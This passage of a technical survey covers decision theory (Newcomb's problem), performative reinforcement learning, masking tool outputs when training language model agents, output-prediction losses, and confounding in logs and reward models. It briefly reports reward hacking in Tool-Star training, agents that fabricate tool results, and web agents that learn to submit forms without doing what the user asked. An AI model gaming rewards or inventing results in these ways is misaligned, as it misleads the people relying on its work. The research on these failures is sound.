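The causal side argues that the closed box is already full or empty, so taking the open one adds 1 either way. In both rows of the table of 200 rounds, being made to take two boxes earns 100 more than being made to take one. On this view, an action should not change the agent's beliefs about things it can't influence. David Lewis accused the evidential side of "managing the news", and Isaacs and Levinstein take up this charge in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*.

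Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that agents who take one box end up richer, averaging 9 instead of 2. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) adds that counterfactual claims can't be tested, whereas an agent can always repeat the actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems, which amounts to evidential decision theory. Defenders of causal decision theory can answer that the agents who averaged 9 mostly faced full boxes, while those who averaged 2 mostly faced empty ones.

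The parasite shows the weakness of the evidential rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people have it, that 80% of them pet a kitten they meet, and that 20% of healthy people do. Petting is worth 1 and the parasite costs 10. The expected values are

evidential: 1 − 0.8 · 10 = −7 for petting, −0.2 · 10 = −2 for not petting

causal: 1 − 0.5 · 10 = −4 for petting, −0.5 · 10 = −5 for not petting

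The evidential agent gives up the pleasure of petting the kitten without becoming any healthier, like the people in the first example who stay away from the doctor. Everitt and colleagues judge decision rules by how much utility an agent gets from following them. They conclude that neither the causal nor the evidential rule is the final answer, because the causal rule does worse in Newcomb's problem and the evidential rule does worse here.

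Some philosophers have tried to reconcile the evidential and causal calculations. If an agent notices its own inclination before it acts, the action may add no evidence about the hidden cause, in which case the two agree. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) finds that a recent version of this idea needs questionable extra assumptions in the Death in Damascus case.

Another approach is to choose what the agent would have committed to beforehand. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how a causal agent could reach the same decision. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. If it gives both possibilities a probability of 1/2, taking one box gains 0.5 · 10 by causing the predictor to fill the box and loses 0.5 · 1 from the open box, a net gain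 of 4.5. They extend this reasoning to many other problems, but the reasoning can fail when a small change in the agent's policy abruptly changes how others behave.

The disagreement matters less to engineers who choose a program before anyone predicts it. Their choice causes the prediction, so installing a program that takes one box is the best choice under both theories. Everitt and colleagues describe a version with a contract that penalises taking both boxes. The causal agent pays to sign the contract, but only if it can sign before the prediction.

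### Learning the value of a whole policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) distinguishes two goals when the environment responds to a policy. A performatively stable policy is optimal in the environment that results from using it. A performatively optimal policy has the highest return once the environment's response is included. In Newcomb's problem, when the predictor knows the policy, taking two boxes is performatively stable and taking one is performatively optimal.

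Practitioners often collect data, optimise a policy for those data, deploy it and repeat. Mandal and colleagues prove that a regularised version, which penalises extreme solutions, converges to a stable policy if the environment's response is weak enough relative to the penalty. The stable policy may still be worse than another policy, and retraining would not reveal this.

Abrupt responses make even stability harder to reach. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026), the agent draws a policy at random for each episode. Some mixture of policies is then always locally stable, meaning that no small change looks worthwhile in the environments that result. But in one of the paper's examples, every mixture falls clearly short of global stability, which requires that no other policy look better.

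To find the optimal policy, a learner can compare the total rewards of policies instead of the rewards of individual actions. If it raises p from 0.50 to 0.55 in the box game and waits for the predictor to respond, its average reward rises from 5.50 to 5.95, so it shifts towards taking one box. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm based on such comparisons between nearby policies. The paper proves that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly, the agent visits every state often enough, and the regularisation outweighs the environment's response.

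A planner that already knows how the environment responds can skip these trials. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that scores whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism allows an agent to keep a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and to choose the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with the same prizes of 10 and 1. Their predictor reads the policy with accuracy α and expects one box with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α), so the average reward is

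10 · [(2α − 1)p + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

This increases with p if 10(2α − 1) > 1, which is equivalent to α > 0.55. The agent took one box above this threshold and two below it, which is optimal.

But the agent received the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The worst-case rule also had no effect, because there was no uncertainty about the environment. Any planner that scored policies with this formula would have made the same choices.

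The worst-case rule did matter in a separate test with two slot machines, where the better one sometimes carried a risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of the simulated worlds had this trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in the trapped worlds was 9.6, compared with about 610 for an ordinary Bayesian agent that had assumed a 1% chance of a trap. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it do worse, with a median regret of 39.6 compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

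### Prices, opponents and other drivers

Customers who anticipate discounts can create the same problem as the predictor. In a constructed example, a bakery has 100 regular customers, and a loaf costs 4 during the day. If the bakery halves the price on some share of evenings, the same share of customers waits until evening and buys nothing if there is no discount. With discounts on half the evenings, 50 people buy at full price and 50 wait. The bakery takes in 300 on days with a discount and 200 on days without one.

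A pricing program that tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to offer a discount will correctly estimate that a discount brings in 100 more. If it therefore offers discounts more often, more customers will wait for them. Once it offers them every evening, the bakery takes in 200 a day, although it would take in 400 if it never offered any. Randomising individual evenings can't reveal this. The bakery would have to compare whole pricing policies, for example in similar towns, long enough for customers to get used to them.

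Opponents who anticipate a policy can be less of a problem. Bell and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game against an opponent who knows the agent's policy and plays the best response to it, only policies with the best guaranteed result can be ratifiable. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, some learners therefore find the optimal policy of playing each move a third of the time.

The example of self-driving cars is closer to that of the bakery. Bell and colleagues imagine a trial in which a car chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the trial would probably favour careful driving. If a company then sold many cars that always drove carefully, people would learn that these cars give way and might cut in front of them more often, as some human drivers reportedly already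 do. Trips would take much longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit would disappear.

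## Tool outputs as data for language model agents

Most software tools don't base their output on predictions about the agent using them. A file system returns the same file to any program that requests it, so the effect of a command doesn't depend on the agent's policy as it did with the predictor. But the agent still has to learn that effect from records, which for language model agents are long texts produced partly by the model and partly by its tools.

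Suppose a user asks a language model agent to repair a program. The model writes reasoning and a command, such as one that opens a settings file. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the command and adds the result, which may be the file's contents or an error message, to the text. The model reads everything so far, writes more reasoning and another command, and continues until it answers or runs out of turns. The complete text is called a trajectory.

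### Which words the policy chose

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, describe each turn as a draw from the policy followed by a draw from the environment. Let h_t be the history before turn t, a_t what the model writes in that turn, f_t the result that comes back, and θ the model's weights. The probability of a trajectory τ is then

P(τ) = Π_t π_θ(a_t | h_t) · P_env(f_t | h_t, a_t)

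The environment's factor is a transition model for tool use.

Reinforcement learning changes θ to raise the average reward. Because ∇P = P · ∇log P, the direction of change is

∇E[R] = Σ_τ R(τ) · ∇P(τ) = E[R(τ) · ∇log P(τ)]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's factors don't depend on θ, so their derivatives are zero and only the policy's terms remain:

∇log P(τ) = Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

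This policy gradient has no term for tool output. Updating the weights can change which file the model opens, but not what the file contains. The outputs still affect the reward and are part of the history for later turns.

The training code has to explicitly leave out the terms for tool outputs. A language model assigns a probability to every word in a text, including words returned by a tool, so code that summed over the whole trajectory would treat a search engine's words as the model's own actions. Engineers therefore apply a mask that limits the loss to the words the model generated.

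A constructed example shows what goes wrong without the mask. A search finds the needed page in half of all runs, and the agent solves its task exactly in those runs. GRPO, a common training method, scores each run by how far its reward lies above or below the average for the same task, measured in standard deviations. Here the scores are +1 for success and −1 for failure. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the result "found". The average push on p is

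without a mask: 1/2 · 1/p + 1/2 · 1/(1 − p)

with an ordinary prediction loss: 1/2 · 1/p − 1/2 · 1/(1 − p)

The first expression is always positive, so training drives p towards 1. Successful runs make "found" more probable, and failed runs make "not found" less probable, even though the search returned it. The second expression is zero at p = 1/2, the correct value.

In *Tool-Star*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the mask while training a 3-billion-parameter model to use a search engine, a web browser and a Python interpreter. The reward quickly collapsed to −1, and they report persistent reward hacking. They suggest that feedback from several tools makes training less stable than feedback from one. Another likely reason is the amount of text, since a page of search results can be much longer than the query that produced it.

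Engineers usually also mask tool outputs when a model learns by imitating recorded trajectories. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this an important detail, because the model did not generate those words. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes training on 30,395 demonstrations, with the outputs kept in the context but excluded from the loss. In *FaithEyes* (2026), some demonstrations contain a deliberately wrong call followed by a correct one, and the training recipe masks the wrong call as well, so that the model doesn't learn to make mistakes on purpose.

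Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a model trained on tool results may learn to hallucinate the environment, for example by writing a search query and then making up the results. A harness that stops the model at the end of each call prevents the simplest form of this, but the model could still put an invented result in its reasoning.

Masks can also fail unnoticed. Verma found that a common masking option depends on markers that the chat template of the Qwen3.5 models lacks. The training program then either stops with an error or masks every word, in which case the model learns nothing, although the loss curve can look normal. Verma recommends checking before training that the mask leaves some words unmasked but none of the tool results.

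### Training the model to predict the results

Although the policy gradient has no term for tool outputs, engineers can add a separate objective for predicting them. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, did this for agents that work at a computer's command line. With one of their models, often fewer than 15% of training runs solved the task, so most runs provided little information through the reward. But even the failed runs contained real file listings, error messages and test results. Their loss is

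L = L_policy(model's words) + λ · L_prediction(tool's words)

The second term is the average of −log p over the words of the output, where p is the probability the model gave to each word. It doesn't depend on the reward, so in the search example it would lead to the correct value of 1/2. It needs no extra runs, because the model already computes these probabilities when it processes the trajectory.

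The weight λ has to be small. Shrivastava and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.2 and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked. At 0.1, the agent's performance stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some runs collapsed, and the agent issued commands whose outputs were easy to predict but useless for the task. The prediction term takes the commands as given, so it doesn't directly reward choosing predictable ones. But the same parameters both predict outputs and choose commands, so training heavily on one task can damage the other. An agent that issues only predictable commands also stops collecting data on other commands.

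They also excluded the harness's warnings about badly formatted calls. The model memorised these within about 60 training steps and learned little from them after that.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, by Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), presents a similar method called PaW with three changes. PaW trains predictions only on turns where the model's choice of action was uncertain. It gives predictions more weight on tasks where the agent performs poorly. Its loss for each word is 1 − p instead of −log p, where p is the word's predicted probability, so that unpredictable details such as product numbers affect training less.

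The last change affects what the predictor estimates. Suppose a command succeeds 60% of the time and the model gives success a probability of p. The average loss is

0.6 · (1 − p) + 0.4 · p = 0.6 − 0.2p

This is smallest at p = 1, so training moves the prediction towards certain success. Lu and colleagues stop training on a word once its probability passes a threshold, so in this example p would hover near the threshold. Either way, the model learns which result is more likely but not how likely it is. Knowing the more likely result may be enough to help an agent act, but a planner that weighs risks would need the 60% figure.

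In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an ECHO-style loss on questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia. The table shows task success in their tests and the two earlier ones, all of which used GRPO for reinforcement learning.

| Method | Test | Model size (parameters) | Reinforcement learning alone | With output prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO | Command-line tasks | 8 billion | 2.7% | 5.2% |
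| ECHO | Command-line tasks | 8 billion, after expert demonstrations | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| ECHO | Command-line tasks | 14 billion | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| PaW | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 77.9% |
| PaW | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 7 billion | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| PaW | Online shopping (WebShop) | 1.5 billion | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| PaW | Online shopping (WebShop) | 7 billion | 66.5% | 70.5% |
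| ECHO-style | Multi-step questions | 1.7 billion | 18.9% | 17.7% |
| ECHO-style | Multi-step questions | 8 billion | 35.8% | 38.2% |

The command-line scores come from TerminalBench-2.0, a public set of 89 tasks. Their standard error is about 1.5 points, so the smaller model's gain of 2.5 points could be chance, while the larger model's gain of 5.6 is harder to explain by chance. On Shrivastava and colleagues' own held-out tasks, the three models gained between 4.7 and 9.6 points. In the question-answering tests, the added loss lowered the average score in 7 of 16 comparisons across models and training methods.

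Ran and colleagues blame irrelevant text in the search results. They train the model to predict only the sentences that made its own next response more probable, and this beat both plain reinforcement learning and the ECHO-style loss in every comparison. But the model then learns to predict the part of a result that the agent goes on to use, rather than everything the search returns. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's fit with the next response is a correlation and doesn't prove that the sentence influenced the decision.

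Shrivastava and colleagues also tested the predictions directly, using 2,168 runs by a larger model. The average loss per output word of their 14-billion-parameter model fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training and from 0.39 to 0.31 on a less familiar set. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed the loss.

In another experiment, they switched off the reward and trained only on predictions for 100 more steps. Success rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and 5.2 points on a mixed set, but fell by 3.9 points on a third. These are the best changes seen during the 100 steps, so they probably overstate what engineers would get by choosing the stopping point in advance. None of the paper's measures counts how often a model invents a result, so the experiments don't answer Verma's objection.

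In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team built two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, mainly to simulate the environment. Given the history and an action, each predicts the next observation in seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search and Android phones. The team trained them in three stages, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. The first stage teaches the models how environments change, the second teaches them to reason before predicting, and the third uses reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions.

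The team reports that the models simulate environments better than existing frontier models on its own benchmark, AgentWorldBench, which compares predictions with real interactions from five frontier models on nine established tests. The team also used Qwen-AgentWorld to simulate about 4,000 environments for training agents, and reports that this improved the agents more than training in real environments alone. An engineer can instruct the simulator to produce rare events, such as a full disk or a search that returns only part of the answer.

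### How much of the gain comes from correct predictions

An agent may improve because it has learned what its actions do, or because the extra training changed something else. Che, Yan and colleagues separated these explanations in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026). They started from a method that rewards a model for predicting the next observation with something close in meaning to the real one. One control condition instead rewarded closeness to a real observation from an unrelated case, and another set the reward by coin toss.

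The results for Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, with the available actions listed in the prompt, were:

| What earned the reward | Accuracy of predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Closeness to the true next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Closeness to an unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
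| A coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on unrelated observations made the predictions much worse but kept 89% of the improvement in single attempts. The coin toss kept 73%. Correct targets still gave the best result for a single attempt.

When the prompt didn't list the available actions, the model trained on correct targets did worst of the three. It solved 9.0% of tasks in one attempt, compared with 14.5% after training on unrelated observations and 14.3% after training on coin tosses.

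A coin-toss reward favours no prediction over another on average, so its benefit must come from some other feature of the training. Che and colleagues found that all the trained models compared alternative actions more often in their reasoning and repeated themselves less. The share of steps spent in loops fell from 24.7% to 1.9% with coin tosses. But the reward also mattered. Shuffling the scores among predictions for the same case lowered single-attempt success from 37.3% to 28.4% with true targets, and from 34.6% to 31.7% with unrelated ones.

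The audit covers this reward method and a form of distillation in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the answer. It doesn't cover ECHO or PaW. The baselines for ECHO and PaW had already received the same reinforcement learning, so a general benefit of training can't explain their gains as easily. But training a model to predict outputs taken from unrelated commands would be a useful control for them too.

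### What the predictor estimates

A predictor trained on an agent's own runs can estimate the effects of the agent's tool calls. A language model's call depends only on the text in its context and a random draw. If the training example contains the same text, h, then P(f | h, a) equals P(f | h, do(a)) for any call a that the model sometimes makes given h, where f is what follows the call. ECHO meets this condition as long as each training example preserves the text the agent saw.

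Records from a teacher, usually a stronger model, may not meet this condition. In a hypothetical example, each of 400 tasks suggests a likely name for a settings file, and the file exists in half of them. The teacher has seen a directory listing that the log omits. The teacher sometimes misreads the listing, so it opens 90% of the files that exist and tries to open 10% of those that don't.

| | Tasks | Teacher tries to open the file | Student tries every time |
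|---|---|---|---|
| File exists | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| File missing | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | | 90% | 50% |

A student trained to predict outputs from this log learns that opening a file with a likely name succeeds 90% of the time, but its own guesses succeed 50% of the time. This is the prize-or-frog problem with a slightly unreliable expert.

The error can lead to worse plans. Suppose a failed attempt wastes three turns and listing the directory first takes one (these numbers are also invented). The student's estimate for a guess is 0.1 · 3 = 0.3 lost turns on average, so it skips the listing. The true average is 0.5 · 3 = 1.5 turns.

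Masking the outputs would stop the student from directly learning the teacher's 90% success rate, but the student would still learn to imitate a teacher that opens files without appearing to look first. It would also see few examples of how to recover from a failure, because only 10% of the teacher's attempts fail, compared with half of the student's.

The remedy is to log the listing or let the student make its own calls. After 400 guesses, the student will have seen about 200 failures, and an ordinary prediction loss will move its estimate to 50%. Reweighting the teacher's records is harder. Verma describes a way to use Claude's trajectories in a reinforcement learning program built for the student's own. The engineer replaces Claude's word probabilities with the student's, because the two models divide text into different units. Verma warns that this makes the calculation well formed but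 doesn't turn Claude's choices into the student's. It also can't restore a listing that only Claude saw.

Some of Qwen-AgentWorld's training records come from agents' trajectories. The team removed the agents' reasoning from these, leaving only actions and observations. Removing the reasoning does no harm if it used only information that remains in the record, because reasoning affects a tool's output only through the call. But if a user had mentioned that a certain file exists and the record omits that message, the agent's attempt to open the file would be evidence that it exists. The simulator would then overestimate how often other agents' guesses succeed. The records begin with a description of the environment's initial state, which reduces this risk if it is detailed enough.

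Something similar may explain why correct targets did worst when Che and colleagues gave the student no list of actions. After training on correct targets, 65% of the student's steps failed to execute an action, compared with 50% after training on unrelated observations. The ALFWorld records came from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If that model could choose from a list of valid actions, most of its actions would have worked, and a student that didn't see the list would learn that actions usually work. The audit doesn't test this conjecture.

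A better-informed teacher can also help. In Guo and colleagues' method, the student makes a call and receives the result. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, is given both and assigns probabilities to the words of the call. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and also trains the student to predict the result. Since the student made the calls, about half of its guesses at file names would fail, and those failures would be part of the teacher's input. This resembles the counterfactual teaching of Ortega and colleagues, except that the teacher learns the hidden fact from the result.

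With an 8-billion-parameter model, Guo and colleagues' method solved 6.4 percentage points more tasks in a customer service simulation than SDPO, an earlier method that uses the same kind of teacher but does not train the model to make predictions. The difference was 10.7 points on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks by writing code. Neither method used task rewards.

### Keeping only the runs that worked

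Even a complete log of the agent's own calls can give a biased estimate if engineers discard part of it. Suppose the student makes its 400 guesses and finds the file in 200 of them. It then completes 80% of the tasks where it found the file and 20% of the tasks where the file was missing (these rates are invented).

| | All runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| File opened | 200 | 160 |
| File missing | 200 | 40 |
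| Share of attempts that opened the file | 50% | 80% |

If engineers keep only the successful runs, the model will learn that 80% of attempts open the file. The filter selects runs by something that happened after the result, so a good result makes a run more likely to stay in the data, even though there is no hidden cause of the call here. Training without a mask has a similar effect, because it favours the outputs that go with high rewards.

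Filtering by what came before the result doesn't cause this bias. PaW keeps the turns where the model was unsure of its action. That uncertainty depends only on the history and the call, so the frequency of each result after a given history and call stays the same. In some experiments without rewards, Shrivastava and colleagues kept only runs in which every tool call was valid. This mostly selects by calls, but it could introduce a slight bias because a confusing output may cause an invalid call later in the run.

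Dong and colleagues kept only trajectories with correct answers when they prepared demonstrations for Tool-Star. This filtering doesn't bias any predictions of tool outputs, because they masked those outputs. They then compared the trajectories with the model's attempts to answer without tools. They used the attempt without tools as the training example if it was correct, and otherwise used the trajectory with tools as a clear example of the advantage of tools.

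Such a selection can make tools look useful even if they aren't. Suppose the model answers every question correctly half the time, with or without tools. In a quarter of the questions, the attempt with tools will be right and the plain attempt wrong by chance. Someone who looked only at this quarter would conclude that tools turn every failure into a success. To measure a tool's benefit, engineers would have to compare all attempts with it to all attempts without it, on the same questions.

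Tool outputs, especially search results, quickly fill a model's context, so engineers often cut long trajectories. This can also bring back the teacher's problem. Suppose the agent lists the directory in its second turn and opens a file in its thirtieth, but the training example contains only the last twenty turns. The agent's own record then lacks the listing, as the teacher's did, and its attempts will again appear to succeed 90% of the time.

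If the agent itself had lost the listing before it chose the file, however, it had to guess, and a record with the same gap correctly shows 50%. So a training example can leave out old text if the agent also had to act without it. If the harness replaced the old text with a summary, the example must include that summary.

### What a result is evidence for

So far we have considered how well a model can predict a tool's output. An agent also has to draw conclusions from the output it receives, and those conclusions depend on how it queried the tool.

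Suppose an agent wants to know whether a supplement improves sleep, and initially gives this claim, X, a probability of 50%. It can search with a neutral question or ask for evidence that the supplement works. The rates below, made up for this example, are the probabilities that the top results support X.

| Query | Support if X is true | Support if X is false | Probability of X after support | Probability of X after no support |
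|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does the supplement improve sleep?" | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| "Evidence that the supplement improves sleep" | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

The leading query nearly always finds support because the search engine looks for pages that match it, and such pages exist whether or not the claim is true. With q for the query and f for the result, the correct update is

P(X | do(q), f) ∝ P(X) · P(f | X, q)

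The agent chose the query, so the query gives it no new evidence about X. But the query affects which results come back, so it belongs in the last factor, the likelihood. For the leading query, the posterior probability of X is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 51%. An agent that used the neutral query's likelihoods instead would get 80%.

Repeating the search makes the error worse. If three leading searches return different supporting pages, and the results are independent once we know whether X is true, the correct odds are (0.95/0.90)³, or about 1.18 to 1, which is a probability of 54%. An agent that ignored the wording of its searches would calculate odds of 4³, or 64 to 1, and be more than 98% sure. Real pages often copy each other, so even 54% may be too high.

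Searching for evidence against the claim can be more informative. Suppose such a search finds contrary evidence 60% of the time if the supplement works and 95% of the time if it doesn't. If the search finds none, the probability that the supplement works rises from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05) = 89%.

An agent can lose track of a query that it understood at the time. For example, the harness may shorten the history to a note that a search found support for the claim, without the query. Suppose half of the searches behind such notes were neutral and half were leading, whether or not the claim was true. A model that learned from many of these notes would give the claim a probability of 0.875/(0.875 + 0.55) = 61%. That is right on average over the two kinds of search, but too low after a neutral query and too high after a leading one.

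The same applies to checks that an agent runs on its own work. If a coding agent writes a test that only checks whether the program starts, most wrong programs will pass too. Verma describes a similar weakness in programs that compute rewards for web agents. If such a program checks only that a form was submitted, and not that its values are correct, the agent learns to submit forms rather than do what the user asked.

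### What the log needs

A record of a language model's tool calls should contain what is needed to rerun each decision. This means the model version, the full context (including any summary that replaced older text), and the exact call, both as the model wrote it and as the harness ran it. When several calls run at once, each result needs an identifier that links it to its call, as in OpenAI's API.

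The log should hold the raw result as well as the text that the model received. In Tool-Star, a second model can read the web pages and summarise what is relevant to the query, so the query shapes the result twice, first through the search engine and then through the summary. Tool-Star also stores results and returns the stored copy when the agent repeats a request. The log should mark these copies, because five identical results may be a single observation.

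The time of each call and the version of the tool matter because tools change. A software package that fails to install in May might install in June, and a web search can return different pages from one day to the next. Dong and colleagues trained their agent with live web search but tested it on four sets of questions with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A model that had learned how often the live search finds an answer might mispredict how often a search of the copy does.

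## User replies as data for chat assistants

A chat assistant gets much of its feedback from people, and developers can use a user's reply to learn what effect the assistant's message had. If the message depends only on the logged conversation and on chance, the replies that follow it show its effect in that conversation, as with a tool call. The user's mood, knowledge and plans affect the reply, but they can influence the assistant's message only through what the user has typed, which is in the log.

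Developers can lose this advantage when they summarise the log. Long conversations rarely repeat, so people tend to compare kinds of message, such as those with and without an apology. In a constructed example of 1,000 conversations, half of the users are upset, and the assistant apologises to 80% of the upset users and 20% of the calm ones. Upset users quit the chat 40% of the time after an apology and 50% of the time without one, while calm users quit 10% of the time either way. Apologies therefore reduce quitting, since 25% of users would quit if the assistant always apologised and 30% if it never did. But because most apologies go to upset users, 170 of the 500 users who got one quit (34%), compared with 90 of the other 500 (18%). A model that conditions on the conversation can recover the 25% and 30% figures because the upset users typed their complaints, but a chart of quitting rates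 by type of message can't.

As with tool calls, the log has to include everything the assistant read. It should also mark which of the assistant's messages the user selected. Many chat programs let people regenerate an answer until they get one they like, so the user's taste affects both which answer stays in the conversation and how the user replies to it.

### Users who choose the model

Many services offer several models, and the people who pick one may differ from those who pick another. In a constructed example, 1,000 people use models A and B:

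| | Users | Chose A | Chose B | Would like A's answer | Would like B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 500 | 400 | 100 | 90% | 95% |
| Experts | 500 | 100 | 400 | 50% | 60% |

In the log, 82% of A's users and 67% of B's users like their answer. If a coin toss assigned users to models, 70% of A's users and 77.5% of B's would like their answer. Easy-to-please and hard-to-please users both prefer B, but in the log A has more of the easy-to-please users.

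Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study this problem with a causal graph of five variables: the prompt and other recorded context X, the user's unrecorded state U, the chosen model A, its output M and the score Y. U affects both A and Y. The choice of model affects the score only through the output. U has no direct effect on the output, because a model given the same prompt writes the same kind of answer for anyone. This is the favourable case, except that the user's unrecorded state also influences which model writes the message.

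They combine three sources of data. A large log records the models that users chose for themselves, a small experiment assigns models at random, and a simulator reruns any model on stored prompts to show what it would have written. Their theorem states that the experiment and the simulator together identify how good each model is. If r(x, m) is the average score of output m for prompt x in the experiment, the value of model a for that prompt is

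Σ_m P_sim(m | x, a) · r(x, m)

In the experiment, the model was chosen at random, and the output depended only on the prompt, the model and further randomness. The people who saw a given output were therefore a typical mix of those who write that prompt, and r measures what such a mix thinks of that output. The weights come from the simulator.

The log isn't enough to estimate r, even for a single fixed text. Suppose A and B write the same answer, which 92% of beginners and 55% of experts like. In the log, A's copy gets 84.6% approval and B's gets 62.4%, because mostly beginners chose A and mostly experts chose B. In the experiment, where both models get the same mix of users, each copy gets 73.5%.

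With enough randomised scores, developers could average the scores for each model without the simulator. The simulator gets more information from a small experiment, because a score for one model's output also helps to judge similar outputs from another.

The log can still reduce random error. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods, most of which use the log in some way. In one benchmark, 20 models summarised 48 news articles. A language model scored the summaries on four qualities, which four types of reader weighted differently. The table shows the regret of three methods, here the average score lost (on a scale from 0 to 1) by not recommending the best model for each article.

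| Method | 2,000 logged and 20 randomised scores | 2,000 logged, 200 randomised | 20,000 logged, 20 randomised | 20,000 logged, 200 randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Both, in a proportion tested on the experiment | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

The experiment alone did worse than the log when it had 20 scores and slightly better when it had 200. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its regret with 20 scores was 0.0170 in one column and 0.0140 in another. The confounded log presumably did well because self-selection seldom changed which model looked best for an article. The researchers simulated that self-selection, and real users may choose differently. In a second benchmark, on repairing software, the ranking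 of the methods depended on how much the score rewarded fixing the bug.

The theorem covers only single answers. In a longer conversation, the assistant's later text depends on the user's replies, and therefore on U. A simulator can rerun a model on a stored prompt, but it can't show what this user would have typed after a different first answer.

### People who judge answers to their own questions

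Developers often train assistants with a reward model that scores answers. They fit it to comparisons in which a person saw two answers, y and y′, to a prompt x and picked one. The usual assumption is

P(person picks y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any difference into a probability, with 1/2 for equal scores.

The person who picks the answer often also wrote the prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that one trait can then influence both the prompt and the choice. In its example, medical experts ask more questions about niche topics and also prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that jargon suits niche questions, and a patient who asks about a rare disease would then get an answer written for doctors.

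Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's main experiment uses a public dataset in which judges picked the more helpful answer to prompts that ask for help and the less harmful answer to prompts that try to provoke harmful answers. Earlier researchers had added artificial judgements for the opposite objective, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the type of prompt matched the judge's objective, from 50% (no connection) to 100% (as in the original data).

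At each level, they trained three reward models on 30,000 comparisons and gave all of them the judge's objective. The basic model treats the objective as one more input. A two-headed model processes the text in a shared part, then has a separate output for each objective. An adversarial version of it also penalises the shared part for keeping information that reveals the objective. The table gives their accuracy on new comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

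| Match in training | Basic, mismatched tests | Two-headed, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Basic, matched tests | Two-headed, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
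| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

As the match increases, accuracy falls on mismatched tests and rises on matched ones, so a developer who tested only on data collected in the usual way would see an improvement. The adversarial design helps while some mismatched examples remain. At a 100% match, all three models do little better than guessing on mismatched tests, and the adversarial model does worst.

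The models knew the objective, so the drop comes from combinations missing from the training data, not from a hidden cause. At 100%, the data contained no judgements of how helpful answers to provocations were. Real logs seldom record what a user was trying to achieve, so developers who train on them would face confounding as well as missing combinations.

Two qualities of an answer can also be hard to separate if they usually occur together. In another test, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar based a quarter of the reward on truthfulness and three quarters on following instructions. When they raised the correlation between the two in the training data from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on comparisons similar to the training data fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On comparisons where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation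 in the full dataset they drew on is 0.63.

### Users who stay silent

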